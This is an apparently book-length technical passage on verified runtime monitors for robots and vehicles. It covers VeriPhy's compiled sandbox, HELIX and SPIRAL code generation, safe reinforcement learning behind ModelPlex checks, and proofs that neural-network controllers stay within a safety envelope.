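Formulas with squares and several units are less suited to 32-bit integers. The braking condition v² ≤ 2Bd still works in centimeters, where the car at 50 m/s has v² = 25,000,000. But the condition that lets a car accelerate for one more cycle contains (v + A·T)². If A is in mm/s² and T in milliseconds, then A·T is in µm/s, and v must be too. The square of 50 m/s is then 2.5 · 10¹⁵, more than a million times the largest 32-bit integer. VeriPhy's arithmetic would turn it into +∞. If the other side of the comparison overflowed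 too, the result would be unknown and the car would brake. Coarser time units would help but reduce precision. Wider integers or floating-point intervals would remove the problem, but Theorems 6 to 8 would need new proofs for the new number format.

The single margin makes sense if the processor is too slow to compute two bounds, or if the condition contains a sine that needs a margin anyway. But it is the easiest method to get wrong by hand, because a margin that is correct for distances up to 2 m may be too small at 200 m.

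## Compiling the checked controller to machine code

The interval semantics lets a processor evaluate both of the sandbox's checks. But the sandbox is still a hybrid program, and its steps for sensing, calling the untrusted controller and sending a speed to the motors have no direct counterpart in ordinary code. The program also does not specify when to use the fallback or how often the loop repeats.

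VeriPhy resolves all of this in a CakeML program. Bohrer and colleagues chose CakeML because it is higher-level than the input languages of other verified compilers, which makes it easier to prove that the program implements the sandbox.

### The loop and its six external functions

In simplified notation, the program's main loop is:

```
loop(state):
    if stop() then return
    proposal  :=  extCtrl(state)
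    command   :=  proposal           if ctrlMon is definitely true
                  fallback(state)    otherwise
    actuate(command)
    reading   :=  sense()
    if plantMon is definitely true then
        clean up memory
        store the reading in state
        loop(state)
    else
        violation("Plant Violation")
```

Before the first cycle, the program checks the initial assumptions. After that, the only choice it makes is between the proposal and the fallback, and the sandbox's safety theorem covers both.

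Everything else comes from outside, through six functions that the user writes in C. VeriPhy generates empty versions of them, and the user adds calls to the drivers of the particular machine:

| External function | Purpose | For the corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| `ffiConst` | supplies the constants | V = 250 mm/s, ε = 220 ms |
| `ffiSense` | reads the sensors | distance in µm, time in ms |
| `ffiExtCtrl` | calls the untrusted controller | a proposed speed |
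| `ffiActuate` | carries out a decision | sends the speed to the motors |
| `ffiStop` | decides whether to end the loop | for example, when the battery is low |
| `ffiViolation` | takes over after a failed plant monitor | for example, stops the motors |

CakeML's theorems cannot cover C code that communicates with a laser sensor, so Bohrer and colleagues use about 150 lines of HOL4 to specify what each C function should do. The specifications describe the outside world as a record that includes the true sensor values. `ffiSense` must return exactly these values and leave the world unchanged. The program must pass it an array with space for one 32-bit word per sensor, which is eight bytes for the robot.

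`ffiStop` has no single correct return value, so its specification uses an oracle, an arbitrary source of answers fixed in advance. The loop ends when the oracle returns 1, and the theorems hold for any oracle that eventually does. The untrusted controller has its own oracle, which can return any numbers, so the theorems need no assumption about the quality of the control software.

A driver that breaks its specification can defeat both checks. Suppose the distance sensor fails and the driver keeps returning the last good reading, 300,000 µm. The controller monitor accepts full speed in every cycle. The plant monitor accepts every measurement too, because it does not compare the new distance with the old one. The robot hits the wall after 1.2 seconds.

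The plant monitor compares t⁺ with ε, so `ffiSense` has to return the time since the last decision. If it returned the time since startup, the loop would end within the first 220 ms or so. If it returned the time since the last decision in whole seconds, a 900 ms cycle would count as 0 and pass the time check.

### Why the program cleans up memory every cycle

A CakeML program keeps allocating memory for new values, and a garbage collector occasionally frees memory the program no longer uses. Normally the collector runs when memory gets short, which could be in any cycle. A pause at the wrong moment would make that cycle last longer than ε, and the plant monitor would end the loop even though nothing is wrong with the robot.

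The program therefore runs a full garbage collection in every cycle, which makes the running time predictable. Bohrer and colleagues report that the overhead is negligible because each cycle allocates very little memory. They suggest that code that allocates no memory would be better for real-time systems.

Garbage collection runs between the measurement and the next command. While it runs, the robot is still moving at its old speed, so the time engineers reserve for computation has to cover both garbage collection and the untrusted controller.

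### From the CakeML program to the machine code

Theorem 10 connects the CakeML program to the sandbox. It assumes that the external functions meet their specifications and that `ffiStop` eventually ends the loop. The program then terminates in one of three ways. Theorem 11 carries this over to the compiled machine code, which adds a fourth possible ending:

| How the run ends | What the theorem states | Which state is safe |
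|---|---|---|
| The initial assumptions fail | The program leaves everything unchanged | No guarantee, but the program has sent no command |
| `ffiStop` ends the loop | The whole run is a run of the sandbox | The final state |
| The plant monitor fails | The run up to the last command is a run of the sandbox | The state before the last command |
| Memory runs out (machine code only) | The program exits with an error | No guarantee |

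The proof of Theorem 10 is an induction over the cycles and uses a CakeML framework for reasoning about programs that call external functions. Bohrer and colleagues proved the theorem once for all sandboxes, so a new model does not require a new proof in HOL4.

Corollary 12 joins the theorems into one chain, here for a run that starts in state ω and ends in state ν:

```
the machine code runs from ω to ν
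   ⇒  the CakeML program runs from ω to ν       compiler theorem, HOL4
   ⇒  the sandbox does, with intervals          Theorem 10, HOL4
   ⇒  the sandbox does, with real numbers       Theorem 8, Isabelle/HOL
   ⇒  d ≥ 0 in ν                                Theorem 4, KeYmaera X
```

The corollary applies to the second row of the table. Besides a verified model and the usual assumptions of CakeML's compiler theorem, it needs four things:

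- **Sound sensing.** Each reading has to equal the true value, because the program stores it as a single point.
- **Correct external functions.** The C code has to do what the HOL4 specifications require.
- **Enough memory.** The program must not exhaust its heap or its stack.
- **An eventual stop.** Bohrer and colleagues justify this by noting that real systems do not run forever.

*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* adds the plan to this list for the simulated car, because an unsafe plan also invalidates some of the guarantees.

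### When the robot is guaranteed to be safe

The corollary is stated for the final state, but it also covers the end of every earlier cycle, because the oracle could have ended the loop after any cycle and its later answers do not affect what happened before. So d ≥ 0 holds after each accepted measurement. In the third row of the table, the same argument shows that the state before the last command was safe, but it does not show whether the state after that command was safe. Between measurements, safety still depends on the real motion following the model.

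Ending the loop normally can also be dangerous. Suppose the robot is moving at 250 mm/s and measures a distance of 60,000 µm to the wall, and `ffiStop` then ends the loop because the battery is low. The final state is safe by the corollary, but the published loop sends no last command to the motors. If the surrounding code does not stop them, the robot reaches the wall 240 ms later.

Running out of memory is worse, because a program that has exited cannot send a stop command. A timer on the motor board that cuts the power when no command arrives for, say, 300 ms would handle this case, but the proof would not cover the timer.

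### Why VeriPhy uses three provers

KeYmaera X can prove claims about hybrid programs, but it can't reason about 32-bit words or compilers. HOL4 has the CakeML compiler but no definition of a hybrid program. Isabelle/HOL can connect the two because it has a formalization of dL, libraries for machine words, and a logical foundation similar to HOL4's.

A theorem proved in KeYmaera X has to be checked before it can be used in Isabelle/HOL. Bohrer and colleagues therefore extended KeYmaera X to export a proof as a proof term, a data structure that records every axiom and rule the proof uses. They then wrote a checker in Isabelle/HOL that goes through a proof term and returns the statement it proves, or nothing if a step is wrong.

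Theorem 5 states that this checker is sound, meaning that if it accepts a proof term and all the arithmetic claims in the proof are true, the statement it returns is correct according to the meaning of dL. The soundness proof builds on an earlier formalization of dL of about 15,000 lines. Bohrer and colleagues added about 7,000 lines for features that practical proofs need, such as assignments of arbitrary values and systems of differential equations. According to Bohrer's project page *KeYmaera X Verification*, the earlier work also has a counterpart in the prover Coq.

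The sandbox proofs have roughly 200,000 steps. Checking them inside Isabelle/HOL would take days, judging by tests with shorter proofs. Bohrer and colleagues translated the checker's definitions into HOL4 by hand and compiled them with CakeML. The compiled checker checks the corridor robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

This recheck does not cover the arithmetic claims. One of them, for the robot, is that d ≥ εV, v ≤ V and ε ≥ 0 together imply d ≥ εv. KeYmaera X uses a solver to decide such claims, and the checker accepts the solver's answers without verifying them. If the solver wrongly reported a claim as true, neither KeYmaera X nor the checker would detect the error.

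### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that has to be right for the guarantee to hold but that VeriPhy doesn't prove. Bohrer and colleagues give a reason for accepting each part:

| Trusted part | Their reason |
|---|---|
| The cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, about 12,000 lines | They are well tested. A wrong safety proof would also need a simultaneous fault in the core of KeYmaera X. |
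| The translation of definitions from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 | Some of it is nontrivial, but an existing exchange format, OpenTheory, could automate it. |
| The parser that reads the proof terms | It is simple, and the checker prints the statement it has proved, so a person can compare it with the intended one. |
| The arithmetic solver | Solvers that produce proofs would fit into the checker, but making them fast enough is an open problem. |
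| Memory isolation between the untrusted controller and the sandbox | Verified isolation exists and is an active research area. |

The VeriPhy paper's list of trusted components omits the C code of the external functions because the theorems assume it is correct. In practice this code belongs on the list, since for a new robot it is the newest and least tested code in the system, while many other projects have used HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL for years.

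The real-arithmetic solver is probably the weakest of the five listed parts, because it is a large program and VeriPhy does not check its answers. The other four are small, easy to inspect or covered by a second tool.

### High-Assurance SPIRAL

SPIRAL is an older system that generates fast numerical code for a given processor. Franchetti, Low and colleagues, in *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017), use it to turn a ModelPlex check into a C function. Their model is a ground robot that drives in arcs among moving obstacles. It may accelerate only if its distance to the obstacle is greater than

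```
v²/(2b)  +  V·v/b  +  (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))
```

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate, A its maximum acceleration and ε the time between decisions. V is now the maximum speed of the obstacle. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can move while the robot brakes. The third accounts for one cycle of full acceleration and its effect on the other two. For a robot at 2 m/s with b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s², V = 1 m/s and ε = 0.02 s, the terms are 1 m, 1 m and about 0.09 m, so the robot needs about 2.09 m.

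SPIRAL rewrites this formula in steps, each applying a rule that replaces an expression with an equal one. It first expresses the formula through mathematical building blocks, here a polynomial in v and the larger of the two coordinate differences between robot and obstacle. It then replaces these blocks with loops, merges and optimizes the loops, and prints C code. The code represents numbers as intervals with floating-point bounds and uses vector instructions to process several numbers at once. The function takes about 100 processor cycles, or 28 nanoseconds at 3.6 GHz.

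Franchetti and colleagues give a two-part argument for correctness. Over the real numbers, the code computes the same result as the formula because every rule preserves equality. Over floating-point numbers, the intervals contain the true values, so the answer is conservative. They add that this holds only if SPIRAL implements the rules correctly. The C compiler must also be trusted, so they propose CompCert, which has a correctness proof, and show that it can produce fast code if SPIRAL unrolls the loops first. However, CompCert would have to support the vector instructions that the finished function uses.

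Bohrer and colleagues object that this approach is not end-to-end, because its rules transform hybrid systems only as text. No theorem connects the meaning of the hybrid program to the intervals or the machine code. They also expect the vector instructions to make verified compilation especially hard.

The speed would be useless for the corridor robot because its distance sensor is slow. A check that must run thousands of times per second, or on a processor with many other tasks, could need it.

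### HELIX

HELIX is a compiler that supplies many of the proofs missing from SPIRAL. It is part of the High-Assurance SPIRAL project and is formalized entirely in Coq (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, *HELIX*, 2025). SPIRAL still chooses how to optimize a formula, then outputs a list of the rules it applied. HELIX replays them using a proved lemma for each, so SPIRAL does not have to be trusted. If a step changes the result or has no lemma, HELIX stops with an error.

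The formula passes through five intermediate languages, each closer to a processor than the one before. The output is LLVM IR, a low-level language that many compilers translate into machine code. For most of the steps, HELIX proves for each program that the translation has not changed its meaning. The last step, into LLVM IR, uses a compiler that Zaliva and colleagues proved correct for all inputs, with some caveats.

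HELIX uses real numbers until the fifth language. In the sixth step, it replaces them with 64-bit floating-point numbers and keeps the sequence of operations the same. It does not prove this replacement correct in general, because rounding changes the results. Instead, each application needs its own numerical analysis showing how much the rounded result can differ and why that difference is acceptable. HELIX guarantees that the LLVM program gives the same result as the formula over the real numbers, within the difference this analysis allows, as long as no input is the special value "not a number". VeriPhy's interval theorem needs no separate analysis for each application, but its results are limited to 32-bit integers.

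The main example in HELIX compiles a check that comes from dL, the distance condition that Franchetti and colleagues had proved sound in KeYmaera X. Zaliva and colleagues prove that a robot using the compiled check stays safe, assuming that the formula correctly models robot safety. HELIX takes this assumption as given instead of linking it to the KeYmaera X proof. The example also includes only the distance inequality and omits the rest of the controller monitor, such as the conditions that forbid the software to overwrite the stored position.

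| | VeriPhy | High-Assurance SPIRAL | HELIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | dL model with safety proof | ModelPlex check | Distance condition proved sound in KeYmaera X |
| Output | Complete sandbox | Function that evaluates the check | Function that evaluates the check |
| Numbers | 32-bit integer intervals, one proof for all programs | Floating-point intervals, no machine-checked link to dL | 64-bit floating-point numbers, one analysis per application |
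| Proof reaches | ARM or x64 machine code | No end-to-end proof | LLVM IR |
| Provers | KeYmaera X, Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 | KeYmaera X for the check, rule by rule afterward | Coq, after KeYmaera X |

Translating LLVM IR into machine code still requires an unverified compiler, and Zaliva and colleagues note that no verified one exists yet for this step. But HELIX's proofs are all in one prover, so nobody has to translate definitions by hand, as VeriPhy requires. A complete tool chain could use HELIX for the arithmetic of a large check and wrap it in a sandbox like VeriPhy's, but someone would have to connect the theorems across Coq and HOL4.

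### Strategies instead of fixed models

VeriPhy accepts only hybrid systems, where a safety proof must cover every permitted choice. In the corridor model, the robot has to be safe for every permitted speed and cycle length. A hybrid game divides the choices between two players. For example, the controller might pick the speed while an opponent picks the cycle length and moves the obstacle. The proof must then show that the controller has a strategy that keeps the robot safe whatever the opponent does.

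An ordinary proof of this claim can show that a winning strategy exists without giving one that a computer could carry out. For example, it may distinguish the cases d ≥ εV and d < εV, although no program can decide between them for arbitrary exact real numbers. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) introduces a logic called CdGL that rules such proofs out. Every CdGL proof that a player can win corresponds to a strategy that a program can compute.

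In VeriPhy, an engineer has to choose a fallback and prove it correct separately, whereas a CdGL proof already contains an action for every situation the player may face. Suppose the proof's winning strategy for the corridor game is to drive at top speed when there is clearly enough room and stop otherwise. That rule is a working controller, and a synthesis tool could generate both the control code and the checks from the proof.

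*Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) shows how to turn a winning strategy for a hybrid game into a hybrid system, and proves the construction correct. The strategy fixes the controller's choices and leaves the opponent's open. Bohrer and Platzer say that this "in principle" allows existing hybrid-systems tools to handle games, including VeriPhy, which otherwise cannot.

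*Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) presents Kaisar, the first language and proof checker for CdGL. Bohrer's summary *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic* reports that follow-up work built constructive games into end-to-end verification tools. However, the theorems about strategies do not remove VeriPhy's assumptions about the outside world. For example, a strategy computed from a stale distance reading can drive the robot into the wall, just as the sandbox can.

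## Running a learned controller behind the checks

The theorems about VeriPhy's sandbox hold for any numbers the untrusted controller returns, so the controller can be a neural network. Writing a learned controller out as a hybrid program is rarely practical. Platzer estimates that an explicit version of the collision avoidance system ACAS X would have had about half a trillion cases.

The controller monitor needs no description of the network, because its formula refers only to the state and the proposed action. If a network proposes 240 mm/s at a distance of 54,000 µm, the sandbox sends 0 to the motors because the distance is below the 55,000 µm threshold, regardless of how the network chose that speed. The same check and proof still apply if engineers retrain the network.

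The robot is now safe but may be stuck. A network without memory or randomness returns the same output for the same input, so it proposes 240 mm/s again in the next cycle, and the robot stays at 54,000 µm until something else changes.

Repeated proposals also make sensor noise more dangerous. Suppose the robot is parked 40,000 µm from a wall, its readings have independent, uniformly distributed errors of up to 30,000 µm, and a network proposes 240 mm/s in every cycle. A check without a noise margin accepts this speed when the reading exceeds 55,000 µm, which happens for one reading in four. The check has a 76% chance of accepting the proposal within five cycles, about one second, and the robot then hits the wall. With the margin from the noisy-sensor model, the check requires a reading of 85,000 µm, which never occurs at this distance.

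### Replacing an action or choosing another one

Many networks compute a probability for each of several actions instead of a single command. For these networks, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer point out in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that VeriPhy's fallback is more drastic than necessary, because the next most probable action may be safe. A mask instead removes all actions that fail the controller monitor, and the program then picks the most probable one left.

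The wider corridor envelope, which requires d ≥ εv for the chosen speed, shows the difference. At d = 50,000 µm, a network might produce these probabilities:

| Speed (mm/s) | Probability | Distance required (µm) | Controller monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.6 | 52,800 | reject |
| 100 | 0.3 | 22,000 | accept |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | accept |

VeriPhy's sandbox would stop the robot, while a mask would let it drive at 100 mm/s. How much masking helps depends on how permissive the envelope is. Under the original envelope, both would stop the robot because 50,000 µm is below the threshold for any driving speed.

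A mask evaluates the monitor once for each possible action, so it suits a short list of actions. For a continuous range of speeds, the program would have to compute the permitted range or fall back to a fixed action.

### Exploring inside the envelope

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to prefer the actions that led to high rewards. It has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad, which is a problem on a real machine. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), use ModelPlex checks to restrict these trials. They call the method Justified Speculative Control. Each cycle works as follows:

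```
if the last cycle passed the model monitor:
    choose among the actions that pass the controller monitor
else:
    choose among all actions
carry out the action and measure the new state
update the learner with the old state, the action and the new state
```

By their Theorem 1, every state the learner reaches is safe if the model has a safety proof, the real environment behaves like the model, and the learner can observe the whole state. This holds during and after training, and for any learning algorithm, because the proof does not depend on how the program chooses among the permitted actions.

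For the corridor robot, the learner may try any speed up to 250 mm/s at 300,000 µm, but at 54,000 µm it can only stop, so it never learns what happens when it drives there. Platzer calls this a drawback and suggests exploring outside the envelope in a simulator. He also describes a simpler arrangement in which training is unrestricted and the monitor is switched on only after deployment. The learner then encounters vetoes that were absent in training, and its performance may suffer.

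Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another and can accelerate, brake or hold its relative speed. They used Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each pair of state and action. After training, they started the car from each of 12,848 initial states and recorded the outcome:

| Training steps | Method | Crash | Falls too far behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
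| 1,000 | With mask | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Without mask | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | With mask | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Without mask | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The mask prevented every crash, as the theorem predicts. In Fulton and Platzer's table, the masked learner fell behind more than five times as often as the unmasked one, although their text states that it fell behind less often. Even after 100,000 training steps, it followed the other car steadily from only 3.7% of the initial states. The proved envelope always permits the car to increase its distance, so a policy that drops back forever is safe. Learning was also far from complete. If each training step is one update, 100,000 steps give fewer than three updates per state-action pair. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how well masked learning performs once training has converged.

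### When the model no longer fits

The last branch of the algorithm permits every action once the model monitor has failed. Fulton and Platzer argue that a model that has just been wrong no longer justifies restricting the learner. To test this, they moved the cars 2 units closer together at random, with a probability of 5%. With these jumps, the masked learner crashed when started from between 3 and 7 of the initial states, and the unmasked one when started from more than 10,500. They attribute all of the masked learner's crashes to the jumps.

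The monitor also served as a reward signal. While the system is outside the model, the learner's reward increases as it gets closer to states consistent with the model. With jumps in 50% of cases, this reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34. With jumps in 5% of cases, the difference was a single state.

This branch would be a mistake on the corridor robot. The exact model monitor fails after a sensor error of 1 mm, so the branch would switch off the mask in almost every cycle and let the learner drive at full speed at any distance. Prebet and colleagues had the same problem in a driving simulator whose physics differed from their model. The published algorithm would have switched off the mask in most states. They replaced the model monitor with a test of whether the state still satisfies the loop invariant, which keeps the mask on as long as the safety proof has a valid starting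 point.

A failed model monitor is evidence that the next prediction may be wrong, but it does not make driving at full speed toward a wall any safer. Free exploration after a model violation should happen only in a simulator. VeriPhy's sandbox exits its loop instead, which suits a deployed robot better.

### Which action gets the credit

When the sandbox replaces a proposed action, the learner has proposed one thing and the robot has done another. Suppose the network proposes 240 mm/s at 54,000 µm, the sandbox stops the robot, and the reward is the distance covered, in this case zero. The training program can record this in several ways:

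| Recorded action | What the learner stores | Effect on later behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Executed (stop) | Stopping at 54,000 µm earned nothing | Correct, but the estimate for 240 mm/s never changes, so the learner may keep proposing it |
| Proposed (240 mm/s) | Driving at 54,000 µm earned nothing and left the robot in place | True only as long as the sandbox is running |
| Proposed, with a penalty | Driving at 54,000 µm cost something | The learner avoids vetoes, including unnecessary ones |

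Recording the proposed action without a penalty is risky if someone later removes the sandbox. The recorded data don't favor stopping over driving at 240 mm/s when the wall is 54,000 µm away, since both appear to leave the robot where it is. Without the sandbox, the robot would cover up to 52,800 µm in that cycle and hit the wall in the next one.

Fulton and Platzer's algorithm masks forbidden actions before the learner chooses, so the robot carries out whatever action the learner proposes, and the update uses that action. This is the cleanest solution when the actions form a short list. However, the learner gets no practice in avoiding forbidden actions, and Platzer warns that a learner trained this way can become too reliant on the sandbox. That doesn't matter if the sandbox stays in place, and removing it would lose the safety guarantee anyway.

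When a sandbox overrides an action, recording the executed action and a separate small penalty for the veto avoids both errors in the table. The penalty has to stay small because many vetoes, including this one, are unnecessary.

### Several candidate models

The guarantee so far depends on a single model being correct. Fulton and Platzer's next paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, starts from several models, each with its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. After each cycle, the program discards every model whose model monitor rejects the measurement. An action must pass the controller monitors of all the models that remain.

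For the corridor robot, suppose that nobody knows how strongly the motors respond. They might deliver 1.0, 1.2 or 1.5 times the commanded speed. The corresponding models need thresholds of 55,000, 66,000 and 82,500 µm, so the robot may at first drive only at 82,500 µm or more. Starting at 300,000 µm, it drives for 200 ms with a commanded speed of 200 mm/s:

| Motor factor | Predicted distance afterward (µm) | Model after a reading of 252,000 µm | Threshold for driving (µm) |
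|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 260,000 | discard | 55,000 |
| 1.2 | 252,000 | keep | 66,000 |
| 1.5 | 240,000 | discard | 82,500 |

One cycle reduced the threshold from 82,500 to 66,000 µm. With the robot's real sensor, the cycle would have achieved nothing, because two readings can be off by 60,000 µm in total, while the predictions differ by at most 20,000 µm.

Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees safety if one of the initial models is accurate, and Theorem 2 guarantees that the program never discards that model. The proof is a short induction. The accurate model always passes its own model monitor, so it stays in the set of models, and every action has to pass that model's controller monitor.

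The assumption is essential. If the true motor factor is 1.1, the reading is 256,000 µm and the program discards all three models. The published algorithm then permits every action, because a condition on all remaining models is trivially true when none remain. An implementation should treat an empty set of models as a plant violation and use the fallback.

To gain information, the active version of the algorithm sometimes forces an action for which the models predict different results. Theorem 3 states that the probability that all wrong models have been eliminated approaches 1 over time, provided that in every state some action is safe under all models and distinguishes each wrong model from the accurate one. The corridor robot does not meet this condition, because below 82,500 µm it can only stop, and all three models predict the same result for a stop.

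Engineers can derive the set of models from a single model. Fulton and Platzer describe transformations that change a model and its proof script together, so the new model also has a proof. These transformations can replace unknown constants with measured values, add a disturbance term, or make a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Another learns linear differential equations from recorded data and derives a controller with a proof.

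The experiment used a cruise control model in which an unknown factor, chosen at random for each episode, scales the acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps, the multi-model method had no crashes and earned a higher total reward than the 2018 algorithm, which had 204 crashes. In a second test, a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian, and the program restored the full set of models between the two tasks. Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs did not cover the code that ran. They point to VeriPhy as the way to extend the proofs to the running code.

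### Bounds that tighten during operation

A finite list of models cannot cover every value of a motor factor that ranges from 1 to 1.5. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one model with unknown quantities and lets the controller use bounds on them. Engineers prove safety once for all values within the bounds, so the envelope grows without a new proof as measurements tighten the bounds.

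For the corridor robot, the test becomes d ≥ θ̄εV, where θ̄ is an upper bound on the motor factor. The bound starts at 1.5, which gives a threshold of 82,500 µm. If measurements lower the bound to 1.25, the threshold falls to 68,750 µm.

The main example is a train that must stop before a given point. The driver commands an acceleration u, but the real acceleration is θu + φ, with θ and φ unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, θ is at least θ_min, and φ is at most φ_max, the train can brake at a rate of at least θ_min·B − φ_max. At 20 m/s with B = 1 m/s², bounds of θ_min = 0.5 and φ_max = 0.1 m/s² guarantee a rate of 0.4 m/s², which gives a worst-case braking distance of 500 m. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.02 m/s², the distance falls to 227 m.

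The loop invariant must be monotone in the bounds, so that tightening them never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. This holds for the train because tighter bounds can only raise the guaranteed braking rate.

In another example, the slope of the track adds an unknown acceleration f(x) that varies with position. It is at most F anywhere and changes by at most k per meter. A measurement gives a bound y at the train's current position, which loosens by k for each meter the train travels. The train first calculates its braking distance using the global bound F, which gives 400 m at 20 m/s with B = 1 and F = 0.5 m/s². With y = 0.1 and k = 0.0005, the slope's effect over that stretch is at most 0.1 + 400 · 0.0005 = 0.3 m/s², so the train brakes at 0.7 m/s² or more and stops within 286 m.

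The measurements contain random noise, so every bound inferred from them holds only with some probability. Feng and colleagues provide a small language for inference rules, and each rule comes with a proof obligation for its soundness. The system is guaranteed to be safe except with a limited probability. A learning program may also decide how to allocate this probability, for example by waiting for more informative measurements before it updates a bound.

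This method is a more practical way to handle an uncertain model than the 2019 method, because a real system rarely matches one of a list of models. It gives a probability instead of certainty, and that probability depends on the noise having the assumed distribution. The train examples assume Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation. A distance sensor whose error stays the same for minutes would violate this assumption, and averaging many of its readings would then produce a bound that is tight but wrong.

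### Proving the network in advance

The controller monitor can also serve before the robot ever runs. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use it as the specification that a network has to meet. Their method is called VerSAILLE. For the corridor robot, with g(d) as the speed the network returns at distance d, the specification is:

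```
d ≥ 0   →   (d ≥ εV  ∧  0 ≤ g(d) ≤ V)  ∨  g(d) = 0
```

The left side is the loop invariant and the right side is the envelope from the controller monitor. The invariant limits the proof to states that a safe robot can reach, so a network may return anything at, for example, d = −1. The specification leaves out the conditions on the clock and the stored distance, which the surrounding software has to meet.

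A tiny network shows what the proof involves. Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, w) for a weighted sum w of their inputs, called ReLUs. Two of them are enough for a working controller:

```
g(d)  =  max(0, (d − 55,000)/1,000)  −  max(0, (d − 305,000)/1,000)
```

The robot stands still at distances up to 55,000 µm. Beyond that, its speed increases linearly with distance, reaching 250 mm/s at 305,000 µm. Each ReLU has two cases, so the formula splits into three linear pieces over the range of distances, and the specification holds on each of them.

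If training had put both bends 2,000 µm lower, at 53,000 and 303,000 µm, the network would return 1 mm/s at 54,000 µm. That speed is harmless, but it violates the specification because the original envelope forbids all movement there. The same network passes under the wider envelope, which requires d ≥ ε·g(d). An overly strict envelope reduces performance somewhat at runtime, but in an offline proof it can make a safe network fail.

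Theorem 2 states that if a network meets the specification, replacing `ctrl` with the network preserves the safety guarantee for unlimited time. The sandbox then no longer needs the controller monitor, but it still needs the plant monitor because the theorem assumes the physics modeled by `plant`, which doesn't include an obstacle approaching at 100 mm/s. The proof also covers the network only in states where the invariant holds, and the plant monitor checks that it still does.

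An offline proof reveals flaws before deployment, and the system no longer depends on a fallback, which some machines do not have. The proof saves little computing time, since the robot's controller monitor consists of a few comparisons. Keeping the runtime check is still sensible, because Theorem 2 treats the network as a function over the real numbers and does not account for rounding on the processor or a corrupted parameter in memory.

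The specifications usually contain products of variables, which most network verifiers cannot handle. The Mosaic algorithm therefore approximates them with linear conditions, passes these to an existing verifier, and rechecks any apparent violation with exact arithmetic. It is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLUs. It also avoids redundant work, producing about 19,000 queries for an aircraft example where naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

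### What the proofs found

Teuber and colleagues studied a set of neural networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Each network has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advice determines which one runs. They checked eight of them against an envelope from earlier work on ACAS X, for intruders in level flight. Two were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one case, after advice to climb, a network advised a descent, and a near collision followed 6 seconds later. Listing all unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network, but the first counterexample usually appeared much sooner, within 3 minutes in the fastest case.

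The two positive results are narrow. They do not cover the advice that no conflict exists, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

The same tool found that an airship controller was unsafe in large parts of its input space. The controller had performed very well in tests because they rarely included the unlikely gusts it could not handle. A runtime monitor would have caught its unsafe decisions one at a time, during flight.

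In 2025, Prebet and colleagues applied these methods to a network that drives a car along one lane of a highway, a case study set by the organizers of the ABZ conference. Their model has two cars with varying acceleration. The controlled car's reaction time and braking power may also vary within limits, and the KeYmaera X proof covers trips of any length. The network computes scores for braking, holding speed and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller that picks the highest-scoring action, subject to the envelope's tests, produces only behavior that the verified model permits.

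The networks supplied with the case study used different actions from those in its written specification. Their "brake" action lowered a target speed by one step. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" would lower the target to 15 m/s, and the car would still accelerate. A monitor that checked only the name of the chosen action would have accepted this as braking. The monitor has to check the acceleration that reaches the car, or someone has to verify the software that turns the chosen action into that acceleration.

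Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network that controls the acceleration directly. Verification took 3.6 hours and showed that it was unsafe. They report 538 crashes in the simulator's default setting and 3,593 in a variant labeled "braking". A network they describe as improved had more, with 4,852 and 8,713. A systematic search found these crashes, so the counts do not measure how often either network would crash in traffic. They do show that ordinary training in the simulator did not produce a network that meets the specification.

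Network size is the main limit of the offline method. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified have 270 ReLUs, and every retraining requires a new proof. The runtime monitor needs the same amount of computation for a network of any size.

### When a network also supplies the measurements

All the networks in these studies take numbers such as positions and speeds as input. Many robots would need a second network to estimate these numbers from camera images. The checks would then depend on the second network, and no proof or sensor specification would support VeriPhy's assumption of sound sensing.

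Suppose the robot is 40,000 µm from a glass door and the vision network overestimates every distance by 50,000 µm. The network reports 90,000 µm, so the controller monitor accepts 250 mm/s, and the robot hits the door after 160 ms. In the model, the robot would be at −10,000 µm at the end of the 200 ms cycle. The network would then report 40,000 µm, so the plant monitor accepts too. The checks for noisy sensors also miss the error, because they compare successive readings and a constant error cancels out.

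Those checks would work if someone could prove that the error never exceeds some Δ. For a laser sensor, the manufacturer's specification provides such a bound. For a vision network, someone would have to prove that for every image taken at distance d, the estimate is within Δ of d. VerSAILLE cannot prove this, because no arithmetic formula describes which images show a door 4 cm away. Testing can only estimate how often the error stays within Δ. If it does so for 99.9% of images and the errors are independent, a robot running five cycles per second gets an error larger than Δ every 200 seconds on average.

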